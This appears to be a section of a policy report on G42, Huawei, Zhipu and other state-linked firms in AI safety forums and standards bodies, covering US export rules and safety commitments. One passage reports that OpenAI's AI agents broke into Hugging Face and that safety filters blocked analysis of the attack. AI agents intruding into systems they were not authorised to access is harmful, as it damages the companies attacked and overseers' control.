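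- G42 and Core42, whose exemption expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise.

G42 and Core42 can keep their status after that date if they become "U.S. companies". Otherwise they must apply for approval again. The commerce secretary then has thirty days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The department weighs American national security and foreign policy in such applications, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its compliance record.

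The rule does not define "US company". Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, in November 2026 that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how seriously to take it. G42 might only need to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares. It could also put its most sensitive operations into a separate unit under American control. The experts suggested that Washington may want a way out if technology leaks to China, leverage in its wider dealings with the UAE, or a stake in a valuable company.

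The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about a larger deal that would give an American company a majority stake. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all applicable requirements.

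American ownership would expose G42 to US warrants, which can reach data that an American company holds anywhere in the world. That would hurt G42's sales of "sovereign AI", a service that promises governments legal and political control over their data. G42 would still be subject to Emirati influence, because its data centres, many of its staff and its main government customers would remain in Abu Dhabi. American involvement also did not prevent Project Raven, which began under an American contractor.

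The rule also reflected considerations other than security. Its text praises the UAE's help in a US military operation against Iran, notes more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and promises a favourable review of licence applications involving MGX. That fund had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and asked for the commerce secretary to testify on possible national security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). None of this shows that G42's controls are poor, but other governments and companies should not treat the exemption as independent evidence that the company is trustworthy.

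### G42's place in safety forums

G42 entered AI safety forums before most of this happened. It signed the Seoul commitments only a month after Microsoft's investment. On 6 February 2025, in time for the summit in France, it published the safety framework that the commitments required.

The framework sets capability thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity vulnerabilities and autonomous decision-making (G42, 2025). If a model comes close to a threshold, the company says it will add safeguards, change how the system behaves or limit its deployment. These steps are milder than the Seoul pledge to abandon a model that no safeguard can keep below the threshold. METR and SaferAI, which specialise in AI risk, advised on the framework.

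G42's "Frontier AI Governance Board" oversees compliance and responds to incidents. Its four named members all work for G42: chief responsible AI officer Andrew Jackson, the heads of technology risk and responsible AI, and the general counsel. Jackson also runs Inception, the G42 company that built the group's safety tests. Such a board can catch mistakes, but it is badly placed to resist the chairman. G42 also promised internal audits, a yearly external review and a public transparency report. The external review could add some independence, depending on who carries it out and whether G42 publishes the findings. The announcement did not name a reviewer.

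Under the Seoul provision on sharing sensitive details with home governments, most companies would have to decide which official should receive the information. G42's chairman is already the national security adviser, so information that reaches him has also reached the government. Another developer that gives G42 a confidential test method should assume that a senior security official can see it.

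G42's first contributions to these forums were mostly public. Alongside the framework, it launched an open leaderboard that measures the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. A security service gains little from published scores. G42 also said it would share threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) with industry partners. This is more sensitive, especially if the partners send their own reports in return.

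In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a software security forum. The chipmaker Nvidia had launched it on 27 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. Nvidia concluded from this that defenders need open tools.

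The alliance had 37 founding members, including Microsoft, Palantir and Hugging Face (Raj, *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*). G42 was not one of them, but news that it had joined came within about a day of the launch. Peng said that open frontier models were essential (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance build and share open-source security tools. Nvidia offered models, data and software for running AI agents, and Hugging Face contributed a safe file format for storing models, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. Anyone can download such tools, so G42 learns little from them that an outsider would not. But the alliance also says it will repair and disclose software flaws. Membership adds hardly any risk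 if members hear of a flaw only when the repair is ready, but if they hear earlier, they briefly hold information that a hacking team could use.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance and vets its members. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told a conference in Prague that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval and that the alliance might not want some companies or organisations as members, Tech.eu reported. He did not give the criteria, so it is unclear whether the foundation looks at a firm's owners, its past conduct or only whether it is on an official sanctions list. Any check on G42 must have been quick, unless it began before the launch.

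### What the conditions check

G42 has accepted many conditions since 2023, but most of them guard against the same few dangers.

| Condition | Danger it addresses | Does it cover domestic surveillance? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of Chinese equipment and investments | China gains access to American technology | No |
| Chip tracking and checks on end users | Someone moves the chips or uses them without permission | Only if the permitted uses exclude it |
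| Microsoft's contract, as reported | Surveillance, and transfer to other governments | Yes, for Microsoft's services and AI chips |
| Renewed US approval after April 2027 | Harm to American security or foreign policy | Only if Washington chooses to consider it |
| G42's safety framework | Biological, cyber and autonomy risks from advanced models | No |
| Linux Foundation vetting | Unsuitable members | Unknown |

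Checks on end users can reveal that a Chinese company is renting G42's chips through an intermediary, but they would not flag an Emirati ministry that used the same chips to search residents' messages, because the ministry is a permitted customer. Under the July rule, the ministry could also buy its own chips without a licence, and it would keep that right even if G42 lost its status in April 2027. The rule contains no test for surveillance, though separate US restrictions on particular buyers and uses still apply.

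Government work is a large part of G42's business. Core42's cloud, built on Microsoft Azure, supports more than 47 Abu Dhabi government entities, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026). Most of them presumably use it for ordinary administration. But its main attraction is that customers control their own data, which probably makes it harder for Microsoft to see how any one agency uses the service. The contract's ban on surveillance may therefore depend on G42 to report its own breaches.

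G42 could reasonably answer that no one asks American cloud companies to prove that their own government does not misuse their services, and that it has accepted more inspection than most of its competitors. Both points have some force, but few of those competitors have a national security adviser as chairman or have been linked in the press to a spying app. G42 could address the concern by publishing the surveillance clause in the Microsoft contract, letting an outside auditor examine its work for Emirati security agencies, and saying which DarkMatter staff and products it took over.

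How much a forum needs those answers depends on what information it shares. The Open Secure AI Alliance has more reason to ask for them than a group that only compares published safety frameworks, at least if the alliance's members learn of software flaws before the public does.

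## Surveillance vendors and Huawei in technical standards bodies

In 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and several Chinese surveillance companies on its Entity List. They lost much of their access to American technology, and Americans needed a licence to give them unpublished technical information. But engineers from these firms served with Americans on many of the committees that write technical standards, and writing a standard together requires exchanging such information.

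Some organisations excluded the listed firms because they did not know whether their ordinary work had become illegal. Over the next five years, the US government exempted much of that work from the licence requirement because it had come to see American absence from the committees as more dangerous than the listed firms' participation.

### How a standard reaches buyers

A technical standard is a document that sets common rules for products or processes, such as the way a camera sends video to a recorder. In the United States private organisations lead the work, and anyone with a material interest can usually take part, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department office that administers the Entity List. A draft typically goes through five stages:

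1. A member, often a company with a product to sell, submits a proposal.
2. Engineers from the member organisations discuss the draft and revise it.
3. The members approve the text, normally by consensus, and the organisation publishes it.
4. Companies test whether their products conform. Some do this at "plugfests", confidential events where competitors connect their products, often before launch, and tell each other what they need to know to fix faults.
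5. Governments and other buyers begin to require the standard.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, works in a similar way, though governments have a larger role. Companies can join its technical groups alongside the 193 member states and submit drafts. The ITU's standards are recommendations and are not binding until a government writes them into its own rules. Developing countries are more likely than others to adopt them as policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

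Adopted standards affect procurement because a city buying cameras can require bidders to meet them. A firm whose proposal became the standard already complies, while its competitors may have to redesign their products or lose the sale.

### The 2019 listings

The Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. US officials have maintained that Huawei's equipment gives the Chinese government hidden access for spying, which Huawei denies.

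On 9 October the department listed 28 more Chinese organisations over the repression of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies: the regional public security bureau, eighteen local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI developers SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) linked all 28 to human rights abuses in a campaign of mass detention and high-tech surveillance. It accused the police of activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies of enabling those activities.

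A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, or is likely to. The committee adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. The October notice, which is a formal accusation rather than proof, gives the same explanation for all the companies and does not describe what each one did.

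The listing requires a licence for all items covered by US export rules, and officials refuse applications by default. They consider a few kinds of goods case by case, such as consumer products that protect against chemical or biological agents. The department has since added other AI developers to the same list, including Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments.

The Entity List limits what others may supply to a firm, but it does not bar the firm from joining a committee, speaking at a meeting or submitting a draft.

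### Surveillance proposals at the UN agency

Less than two months after the October listings, the Financial Times published *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, an article on leaked documents from the ITU. It reported that Dahua, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and the state-owned operator China Telecom were among the Chinese companies that had proposed standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The newspaper saw the proposals as part of an effort to open new markets in developing countries.

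The drafts proposed common specifications that would let different companies' surveillance systems work together, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019). A police force could then, for example, connect one company's cameras to another's face-recognition software. This would be convenient for any buyer but would also make it easier to follow a person across a whole city. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reported that human rights campaigners called the proposals a threat to civil liberties.

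These reports describe proposals, so they show what the companies wanted. They don't show what the ITU accepted or that anyone broke its rules. Companies everywhere, including American ones, propose standards that suit their own products.

The campaigners objected to how the technology was likely to be used. A committee of engineers is poorly placed to deal with that objection, because a format for exchanging images of faces can be technically sound and still help the police track an ethnic minority. Dahua's listing under a US export rule did not settle the matter either, because such a rule does not determine whose drafts a UN agency considers.

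### How the listings disrupted technical bodies

Huawei was taking part in more than 400 standards organisations when the United States listed it, according to Gesmer Updegrove (2020), a Boston law firm. Each organisation had to decide whether Huawei could stay. The existing exemptions in export law did not fit standards work well, and the firm's lawyers thought it was very unclear how an organisation could qualify for one.

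Some bodies acted within days. In *Recent OFA action concerning Huawei*, Grun (2019) told members of the OpenFabrics Alliance, an industry group for high-speed computer networking, that the alliance was suspending Huawei's active participation. He said the suspension was temporary while the alliance worked out how to comply, and that the alliance deeply valued Huawei's engagement.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, tried to separate its open activities from its closed ones. It has members around the world but is a New York corporation, so US law governs all its work. Listed firms could not order even everyday goods, such as a coffee mug, from the United States. Under the guidance that IEEE (2019) issued on 22 May, people from these firms could still attend public conferences and submit papers. They could not join private technical discussions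 or see other people's papers before IEEE had accepted them, which ruled out ordinary peer review.

The limits on reviewers lasted eleven days. Chinese scientists protested, and the US government told IEEE that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*. On 2 June, IEEE (2019) let employees of listed firms serve as editors and reviewers again. It still warned members that technical emails to those employees might fall under the export rules, and told anyone planning a private conversation with them to consult a lawyer.

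The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) had 492 member teams in 92 countries in 2019. These teams handle cyberattacks and software flaws for companies, governments and universities. FIRST suspended Huawei after taking legal advice on changes to the export rules. Huawei could no longer join the special interest groups where members discussed threats in detail, or use FIRST's automated system for sharing information about malware, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei has been temporarily suspended from membership*.

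The suspension may have harmed others besides Huawei. The Wall Street Journal reported that the suspension could make it harder for the company to fix flaws in its own systems, and phone companies around the world, including some rural carriers in the United States, ran Huawei equipment. FIRST said it regretted the decision and would work with Huawei and the US government to resolve the situation.

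Huawei's product security team has not been a member of FIRST since 2 September 2019, according to a directory kept by TF-CSIRT, a European network of incident-response teams. The entry, last changed in November 2025, also shows that the team became a full member of a network for African and Islamic countries in January 2021.

IEEE could restore reviewers quickly because reviewing leads to a publication, and export law restricts publications less. FIRST could not make the same argument, since its members exchange much of their information because it is not yet public. An AI forum for sharing incidents would be much more like FIRST than like a journal.

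### What the export rules count as technology

US export rules define "technology" as information, in any form, needed for activities such as developing, producing or using a product. As IEEE warned its members, a person can export technology in an email or a conversation, and a violation can bring a large fine or prison. A debate about whether governments should license AI models would not count as technology, but detailed instructions for testing a model might.

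Published information is exempt from the licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts unclassified information as published once the public can obtain it and is free to pass it on. The publisher may charge a fee or require membership, as long as anyone interested can pay or join. The exemption makes practical sense because a listed firm can read a public website even if an American company has no licence to send it the same page.

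The same reasoning applies to open-source software. A week after Huawei's listing, the Linux Foundation (2019) responded to questions about a listed member by saying that the software its projects published was not subject to the export rules, at least where it did not involve encryption. Developers could therefore keep working publicly with Huawei while other organisations were suspending it.

The finished text of a technical standard is usually public, but the drafts, arguments and test results that lead to it often are not.

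### How the standards exception grew

The department widened the exception in four steps between 2019 and 2024.

| Date | Who could receive information | What Americans could release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 (temporary licence) | Huawei | What was necessary to develop 5G standards in a recognised body |
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Low-level technology and software, within a "standards organization" |
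| September 2022 | All firms listed under the main Entity List provision | Low-level technology and software, and some cryptography, for a standard meant for publication |
| July 2024 | Any recipient | The same items, for a published standard or one meant for publication |

"Low-level" items here are those that the export rules cover but the department has not put on its control list, and those that it controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

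The June 2020 rule responded to requests from technology and telecoms companies, according to the law firm Wiley's *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020). The rule covered only Huawei, but American companies also met SenseTime, Hikvision and other listed firms in committees, and some American companies stopped sharing information there. Standards bodies began to see the United States as a bad place to hold meetings.

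The next rule extended the exception to other listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said it wanted to stop worries about export compliance from impeding American leadership in standards. The rule immediately affected the surveillance-camera industry. Its standards body, ONVIF, had cut off Hikvision and Dahua from certain members-only information in 2019, as it had done with Huawei, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Security industry reels from blacklisting of Hikvision, Dahua*. By October 2022 it had reinstated both camera makers, the trade journalist Bosch (2022) reported in *Hikvision, Dahua Reinstated to Full ONVIF Standards Participation*. ONVIF's *Media statement on member companies affected by U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022) confirmed that listed companies could join its working groups and committees and submit products to its conformity programme.

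Hikvision and Dahua returned to writing surveillance standards with Americans while still on the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. The Commerce Department allowed this because it had decided that excluding them from technical committees did more harm than good to American interests, not because it had cleared them of the accusation.

Many organisations still found the 2022 exception too narrow. It did not cover firms that the department had restricted under other provisions, and the department had added more than 400 such firms to the Entity List since June 2020. Companies had to keep checking who was attending meetings. One commenter expected its lawyers to forbid attendance at any meeting where a listed firm might be present.

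Two of the complaints concerned safety directly. One organisation said the limits kept it from getting timely information about cyber incidents and software flaws. Another commenter pointed out that many listed firms are large and find flaws themselves. If committees shut them out, they may develop rival standards and keep those discoveries to themselves.

The July 2024 rule went further and removed qualifying standards work from the export rules entirely. Americans doing this work no longer have to check whether a recipient is on the Entity List or is a restricted military user, though other sanctions laws may still apply. The rule also covers work on existing standards, such as conformity testing. The department concluded that the threat from giving up American participation "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology.

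That judgement is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The department drew on nine relevant comments, several of them from organisations that would benefit from lighter rules. It describes Americans withdrawing from committees but doesn't measure how often they did so or which standards they lost as a result. The argument is strongest for technical details that a competent rival could work out alone, and the rule roughly keeps to these by covering only low-level items.

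The July 2024 rule appears to be the latest change to the exception. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, a guide for open-source developers, calls it the most recent revision.

### One test method, three ways to share it

Suppose SenseTime asks a US laboratory for its method of detecting whether an AI model conceals dangerous abilities during tests. The laboratory has not published the method and does not plan to.

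If the laboratory emails the method to SenseTime or explains it by phone, it is probably exporting technology to a listed firm, so it needs a licence and should expect a refusal. The 2019 notice makes no exception for information that would make SenseTime's products safer.

For now, the restrictions do not cover a SenseTime subsidiary that is not itself on the list, as long as the laboratory is not using it to reach the parent. In September 2025 the department adopted an "Affiliates Rule", which would extend the restrictions to foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed firms. The rule adds stakes together, so two listed firms holding 30 and 20 percent would meet the threshold, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The department suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as Crowell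 & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reported. China suspended its restrictions on exporting rare earth minerals in return, so whether the laboratory may deal with the subsidiary after that date could depend on a negotiation over those minerals.

The laboratory might also submit the method to a committee that is writing a standard for AI testing and has SenseTime as a member. It needs no licence if it releases the method for work on the standard, the committee intends to publish the standard, and the method is low-level technology. A general procedure for questioning a model probably qualifies. A test that contains detailed instructions for making a pathogen might not, because the department controls some of that knowledge more strictly. Under the June 2020 rule, the laboratory could have shared the method this way with Huawei but not with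 SenseTime.

The publication condition applies to the standard, not to everything members say while writing it, so SenseTime could learn details that never appear in the final text. But if its engineer asked the laboratory for help with one of SenseTime's own products after the meeting, and the help had nothing to do with the standard, the licence requirement would apply again.

Finally, the laboratory could publish the method on its website, where anyone, including SenseTime, could read it. It would not need a licence to do so. The exemption for published information lacks the committee exception's low-level condition, so the laboratory might lawfully publish a method that it could not show to the committee.

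The law may therefore forbid the laboratory from sending the method to one firm but let it publish the method for everyone, including that firm. This makes sense as export policy because controls on public information would be very hard to enforce. But it is a poor guide to safety, because what is allowed depends largely on how the information is shared and much less on the harm it could do.

The rules' exceptions may also not cover closed exchanges like FIRST. AI incident reports that members share in confidence are not published, and they may not be part of work on a standard. Some commenters asked the department to extend the standards exception to general information-sharing among members of standards organisations, but the 2024 definition still requires a link to a standard. It is therefore easier for a listed developer to help write the rules for reporting AI incidents than to receive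 the reports.

### Evidence of abuse

The most specific accusation against a participant concerns Futurewei, Huawei's American research company. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) told Futurewei that it had "systematically advanced Huawei's strategic objectives" in international standards bodies while presenting itself as an independent American company. The committee based this on public reporting, and it remains an allegation. Futurewei describes its work as open innovation with open-source communities.

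If the allegation is true, the main fault was concealment. Members can allow for Huawei's interests when they know that an engineer supporting a proposal works for Huawei, but not when they think the engineer is independent. Concealment is easy because many standards bodies do not require participants to reveal which company they represent, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says affiliations are generally not known. The Affiliates Rule would not help, since it exempts American companies even when a listed firm owns them.

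Governments can also try to influence a committee by organising its members. The bureau says that adversarial countries coordinate and subsidise their companies' work in standards bodies. Companies that vote together as their government wishes could defeat a better proposal without breaking any rule.

Even so, the evidence suggests that abuse by Chinese firms is the exception. Huawei alone worked in more than 400 organisations, and the known accusations of misconduct are few by comparison. IEEE and FIRST both cited US law when they restricted Huawei, and neither accused it of misusing their processes. In 2022 and again in 2024, the US government, which had good reason to look for such misuse, made it easier for Americans to work with listed firms. None of this is a systematic check, and concealed influence is hard to find when participants don't have to say who employs them. A standards body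 could reduce that risk with little effort by requiring every participant, Chinese or not, to disclose their employer and who pays for their work.

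## Zhipu: a signatory of safety commitments on the US Entity List

Zhipu, a Beijing company that now calls itself Z.ai, develops the GLM family of AI models. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Eight months later the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military.

The department published no evidence for the accusation, which Zhipu rejected. Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but an independent review in July 2026 found that it had not done so.

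### The listing and Zhipu's reply

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began developing its GLM models in 2020 and released one for anyone to download in 2022. By January 2025 it ranked third in China among companies selling language models to businesses, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

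The Commerce Department announced the listing of Zhipu and nine related companies on 15 January 2025. The only reason it gave was that all ten advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. As with the surveillance companies listed in 2019, officials refuse licences by default.

The same rule listed an unrelated Beijing company that the Bureau of Industry and Security said was helping to develop lithography technology, which prints circuits onto chips, for advanced Chinese chip factories. The bureau was much less specific about Zhipu, naming no product, contract or military customer. Officials may well have had more details, but they do not have to publish the facts behind a listing. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), added only that there were consequences for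 supporting China's military modernisation.

Zhipu replied the same day in a statement, which Geopolitechs' newsletter article *Zhipu AI* reproduces in full. The company said the decision "lacks factual basis" and would not materially affect its business, because it controlled its own core technology. It also promised to keep competing abroad while following "the highest safety standards". It did not mention the military, so it left open whether it had military customers.

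The accusation also concerns the armed forces, not an intelligence agency. A company that helps an army use AI does not necessarily pass what it learns from other developers to an intelligence agency. The listing is therefore weak evidence about where information shared with Zhipu would go, which is the question that matters most to a forum.

### State money and government contracts

Zhipu's financial links to the Chinese state are less disputed. OpenAI's June 2025 newsletter *Chinese Progress at the Front* put state-backed investment in Zhipu at more than $1.4 billion. OpenAI also said that Zhipu had won many government contracts and helped set national AI standards, and that its leaders often met Communist Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang.

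OpenAI did not name the state investors or give the size of their stakes, so its figure does not show whether they control Zhipu. Several local funds with small holdings would have much less say than one investor that could appoint the managers. A fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco also invested in Zhipu as part of a $400 million funding round. Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) also reported that the Chinese government backed Zhipu, though the article was mainly about OpenAI's claims.

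The contracts are similarly hard to judge because OpenAI did not say which agencies had signed them, and a chatbot for a city's tax office is a very different product from one for the police. The meetings with officials are even weaker evidence. According to Singer, Li also invited the head of DeepSeek, a rival Chinese developer, to comment on a draft of the government's annual report, so Chinese leaders appear to meet the heads of most prominent AI companies.

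OpenAI had a commercial reason to stress these ties. Zhipu was offering governments in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa their own national AI systems, some of them running on Huawei hardware. OpenAI had begun selling a similar service, OpenAI for Countries, a month earlier, and Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* described the two companies as direct competitors. OpenAI's account may still be true, but it did not publish the underlying records, so readers have to trust its summary.

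OpenAI said that Zhipu offered foreign governments advice on AI governance and set up safety laboratories abroad, including one in Dubai, as part of an effort to present Chinese AI as "responsible, transparent and audit-ready". If so, Zhipu's signature on the Seoul commitments has commercial value, because the company can tell a government in Kenya or Malaysia that it made the same promises as Google and OpenAI. That makes it more important to know whether Zhipu kept them.

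### Two years as a signatory

In mid-2025 Zhipu said it had kept the main promise. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked companies about the state of their safety frameworks, Zhipu chose the answer "Published & Implementation in progress". But a year later, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that the company had no published framework.

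The institute does not explain the contradiction. Zhipu may have been counting a document that the reviewers did not regard as a framework. Even so, a published framework is meant to let outsiders check a company's conduct against its own limits, which they cannot do if specialists cannot find the document.

Some of Zhipu's other answers in 2025 were more reassuring. It said a written policy required it to notify a regulator if tests showed a model was too dangerous to deploy, even if it never released the model. OpenAI and xAI both said they had no such policy. Zhipu also reported that it had trained its model to perform dangerous tasks, including in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, to see how harmful it could become. The two American companies had not run that test. However, Zhipu refused to describe its safety team, calling this confidential, and nobody outside the company has publicly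 confirmed its answers.

The notification policy is good safety practice, but it means Chinese officials would be among the first to learn of a dangerous new capability. The arrangement comes from the Seoul text, under which every signatory is supposed to share sensitive details with its home government.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu an F. The company received a D the following winter and a D- in July 2026, when it came fifth of nine companies. The seven experts on the 2026 panel found it more open than its Chinese competitors and credited it with some real ability to respond to incidents. They were much less impressed by its plans for highly advanced AI, which consisted mainly of following government guidance, an approach the report called "complete passivity".

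Zhipu's failure to publish a framework seems to reflect the lack of enforcement behind such pledges, and does not suggest that the company is hiding something for the state. Mistral, a French company that also made the Seoul pledge, has not published one either, and it came last in the 2026 index. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists documents from other signatories, including G42, the South Korean company Naver and the Canadian company Cohere. But publication has not guaranteed firm commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development as their models approached danger limits.

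The US listing does not appear to have excluded Zhipu from any governance forum. The Seoul commitments have no procedure for expelling a signatory, and since 2024 American engineers have been free to work with listed firms on most published standards. Zhipu also answered the institute's survey again in 2026, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. American members of a closed exchange of test methods or incident reports, however, might need a licence to include Zhipu.

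### China's own commitments

The organisers of the Seoul commitments also approached Chinese companies other than Zhipu, but these did not join in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of promises called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments.

Singer found the two texts very similar, with some identical wording, and thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. In both, companies promise to attack their own models to find severe dangers, to be open about what the models can do and to set up internal safety teams. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and includes a promise about open-source models that has no close equivalent in the Seoul text.

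The most important difference is that the Seoul commitments centre on risk thresholds that a company's models must not cross. The Chinese companies promise to assess and prevent the risk of misuse in "frontier fields", but Singer found no similar emphasis on fixed limits. He suggested that such limits might have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to help the economy grow. Signing the Chinese text is therefore no substitute for the framework that Zhipu owes under the Seoul commitments.

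The Chinese state was also much more involved in the process. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the work. Similar groups had drafted voluntary recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Because these commitments could also become law, a Chinese company may take them more seriously than their voluntary status suggests. The ministry's role gives foreign forums a reason to treat the signatories' safety work as partly state policy, but it does not show that a security service was involved.

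### The association that represents China abroad

In February 2025, at the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government, whereas the British and American institutes test models themselves.

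The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the institute behind the December commitments. Its leaders said it had government support, which is plausible, but its exact legal relationship with the state is unclear. People closely connected with it include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity; and Zeng Yi, who also sat on the panel that graded Zhipu in 2026.

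The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which also sits under the industry ministry, has the best documented security-related tie. By its own description, one arm of CCID serves the military industry, providing testing services and helping turn joint military and civilian innovations into products. Singer and colleagues called CCID the most surprising member because it had little connection to AI. They thought it might be there to provide administrative support, or to promote industrial growth in a group otherwise concerned with safety.

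CCID's work ties it to the defence industry, but the research on the association does not link CCID to an intelligence agency. Still, a foreign institute that sends a confidential document to the whole association should assume that CCID can read it. The risk is small as long as the members only discuss principles. To compare test methods, a foreign institute could deal directly with a member that tests models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead of going through the association.

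The association also shows why a simple rule against government ties would not work well in China. Yao, Zeng and their colleagues are among the Chinese experts most worried about catastrophic risks, and their access to officials gives them influence over policy. A forum that excluded them for that access would lose the people most likely to pass its warnings to Chinese officials.

### The allegations against DeepSeek and Alibaba

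US officials have made more serious allegations against two other signatories of the December commitments, but in less formal ways.

| Company | Source of the allegation | Main claim | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Commerce Department rule, January 2025 | Its AI research advances China's military modernisation | None beyond the stated reason |
| DeepSeek | Unnamed State Department official, June 2025 | It supports military and intelligence operations | A count of procurement records, without the records |
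| Alibaba | Leaked White House memo, November 2025 | It supports military operations against US targets | Press descriptions of the memo |

The official who accused DeepSeek spoke to Reuters, whose report NDTV published as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official said the company had "willingly" helped China's armed forces and intelligence services and shared user information with the state's surveillance system. The official also accused DeepSeek of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted American chips, but would not say whether it had succeeded. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices or the chips.

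The official's most concrete claim was that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the count is right, it may include units that bought computers to run DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download for free. The official seems to have expected this objection and said the company's support went "above and beyond" open access to its models, including technical services to military research institutes. Records of those services would be much better evidence than the count, but the official did not release any.

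In January 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). He cited Nvidia documents about the technical help. But a military can use an open model such as DeepSeek's without the developer's help or knowledge, so the military's use alone does not show that DeepSeek cooperated.

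The claims about Alibaba came from a memo that the Financial Times described in November 2025. The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports* reports that the memo contained declassified top-secret intelligence, but the newspaper did not specify the operations or capabilities involved. Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* adds that the memo accused Alibaba of giving customers' internet addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records to the authorities and the military. The Financial Times could not verify any of this. Alibaba called the claims "completely false" and suggested that someone had leaked them to damage a trade agreement between the United States and China.

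The evidence is firmer for an older link between Alibaba and the defence industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba co-founded a satellite-positioning company in 2015 with Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, and the two worked together on uses of China's satellite-navigation system in 2019. Satellite positioning has many civilian uses, so the partnership shows a business relationship with an arms maker, not the conduct the memo described. In October 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that Alibaba belonged on its list of companies that aid the Chinese military.

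In a press release responding to the memo, Moolenaar said that Alibaba "has no choice" but to hand over customer data and software vulnerabilities to the Communist Party (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). This is an argument about what Chinese law can require, not evidence that Alibaba has handed over either, and it would apply equally to Zhipu and DeepSeek.

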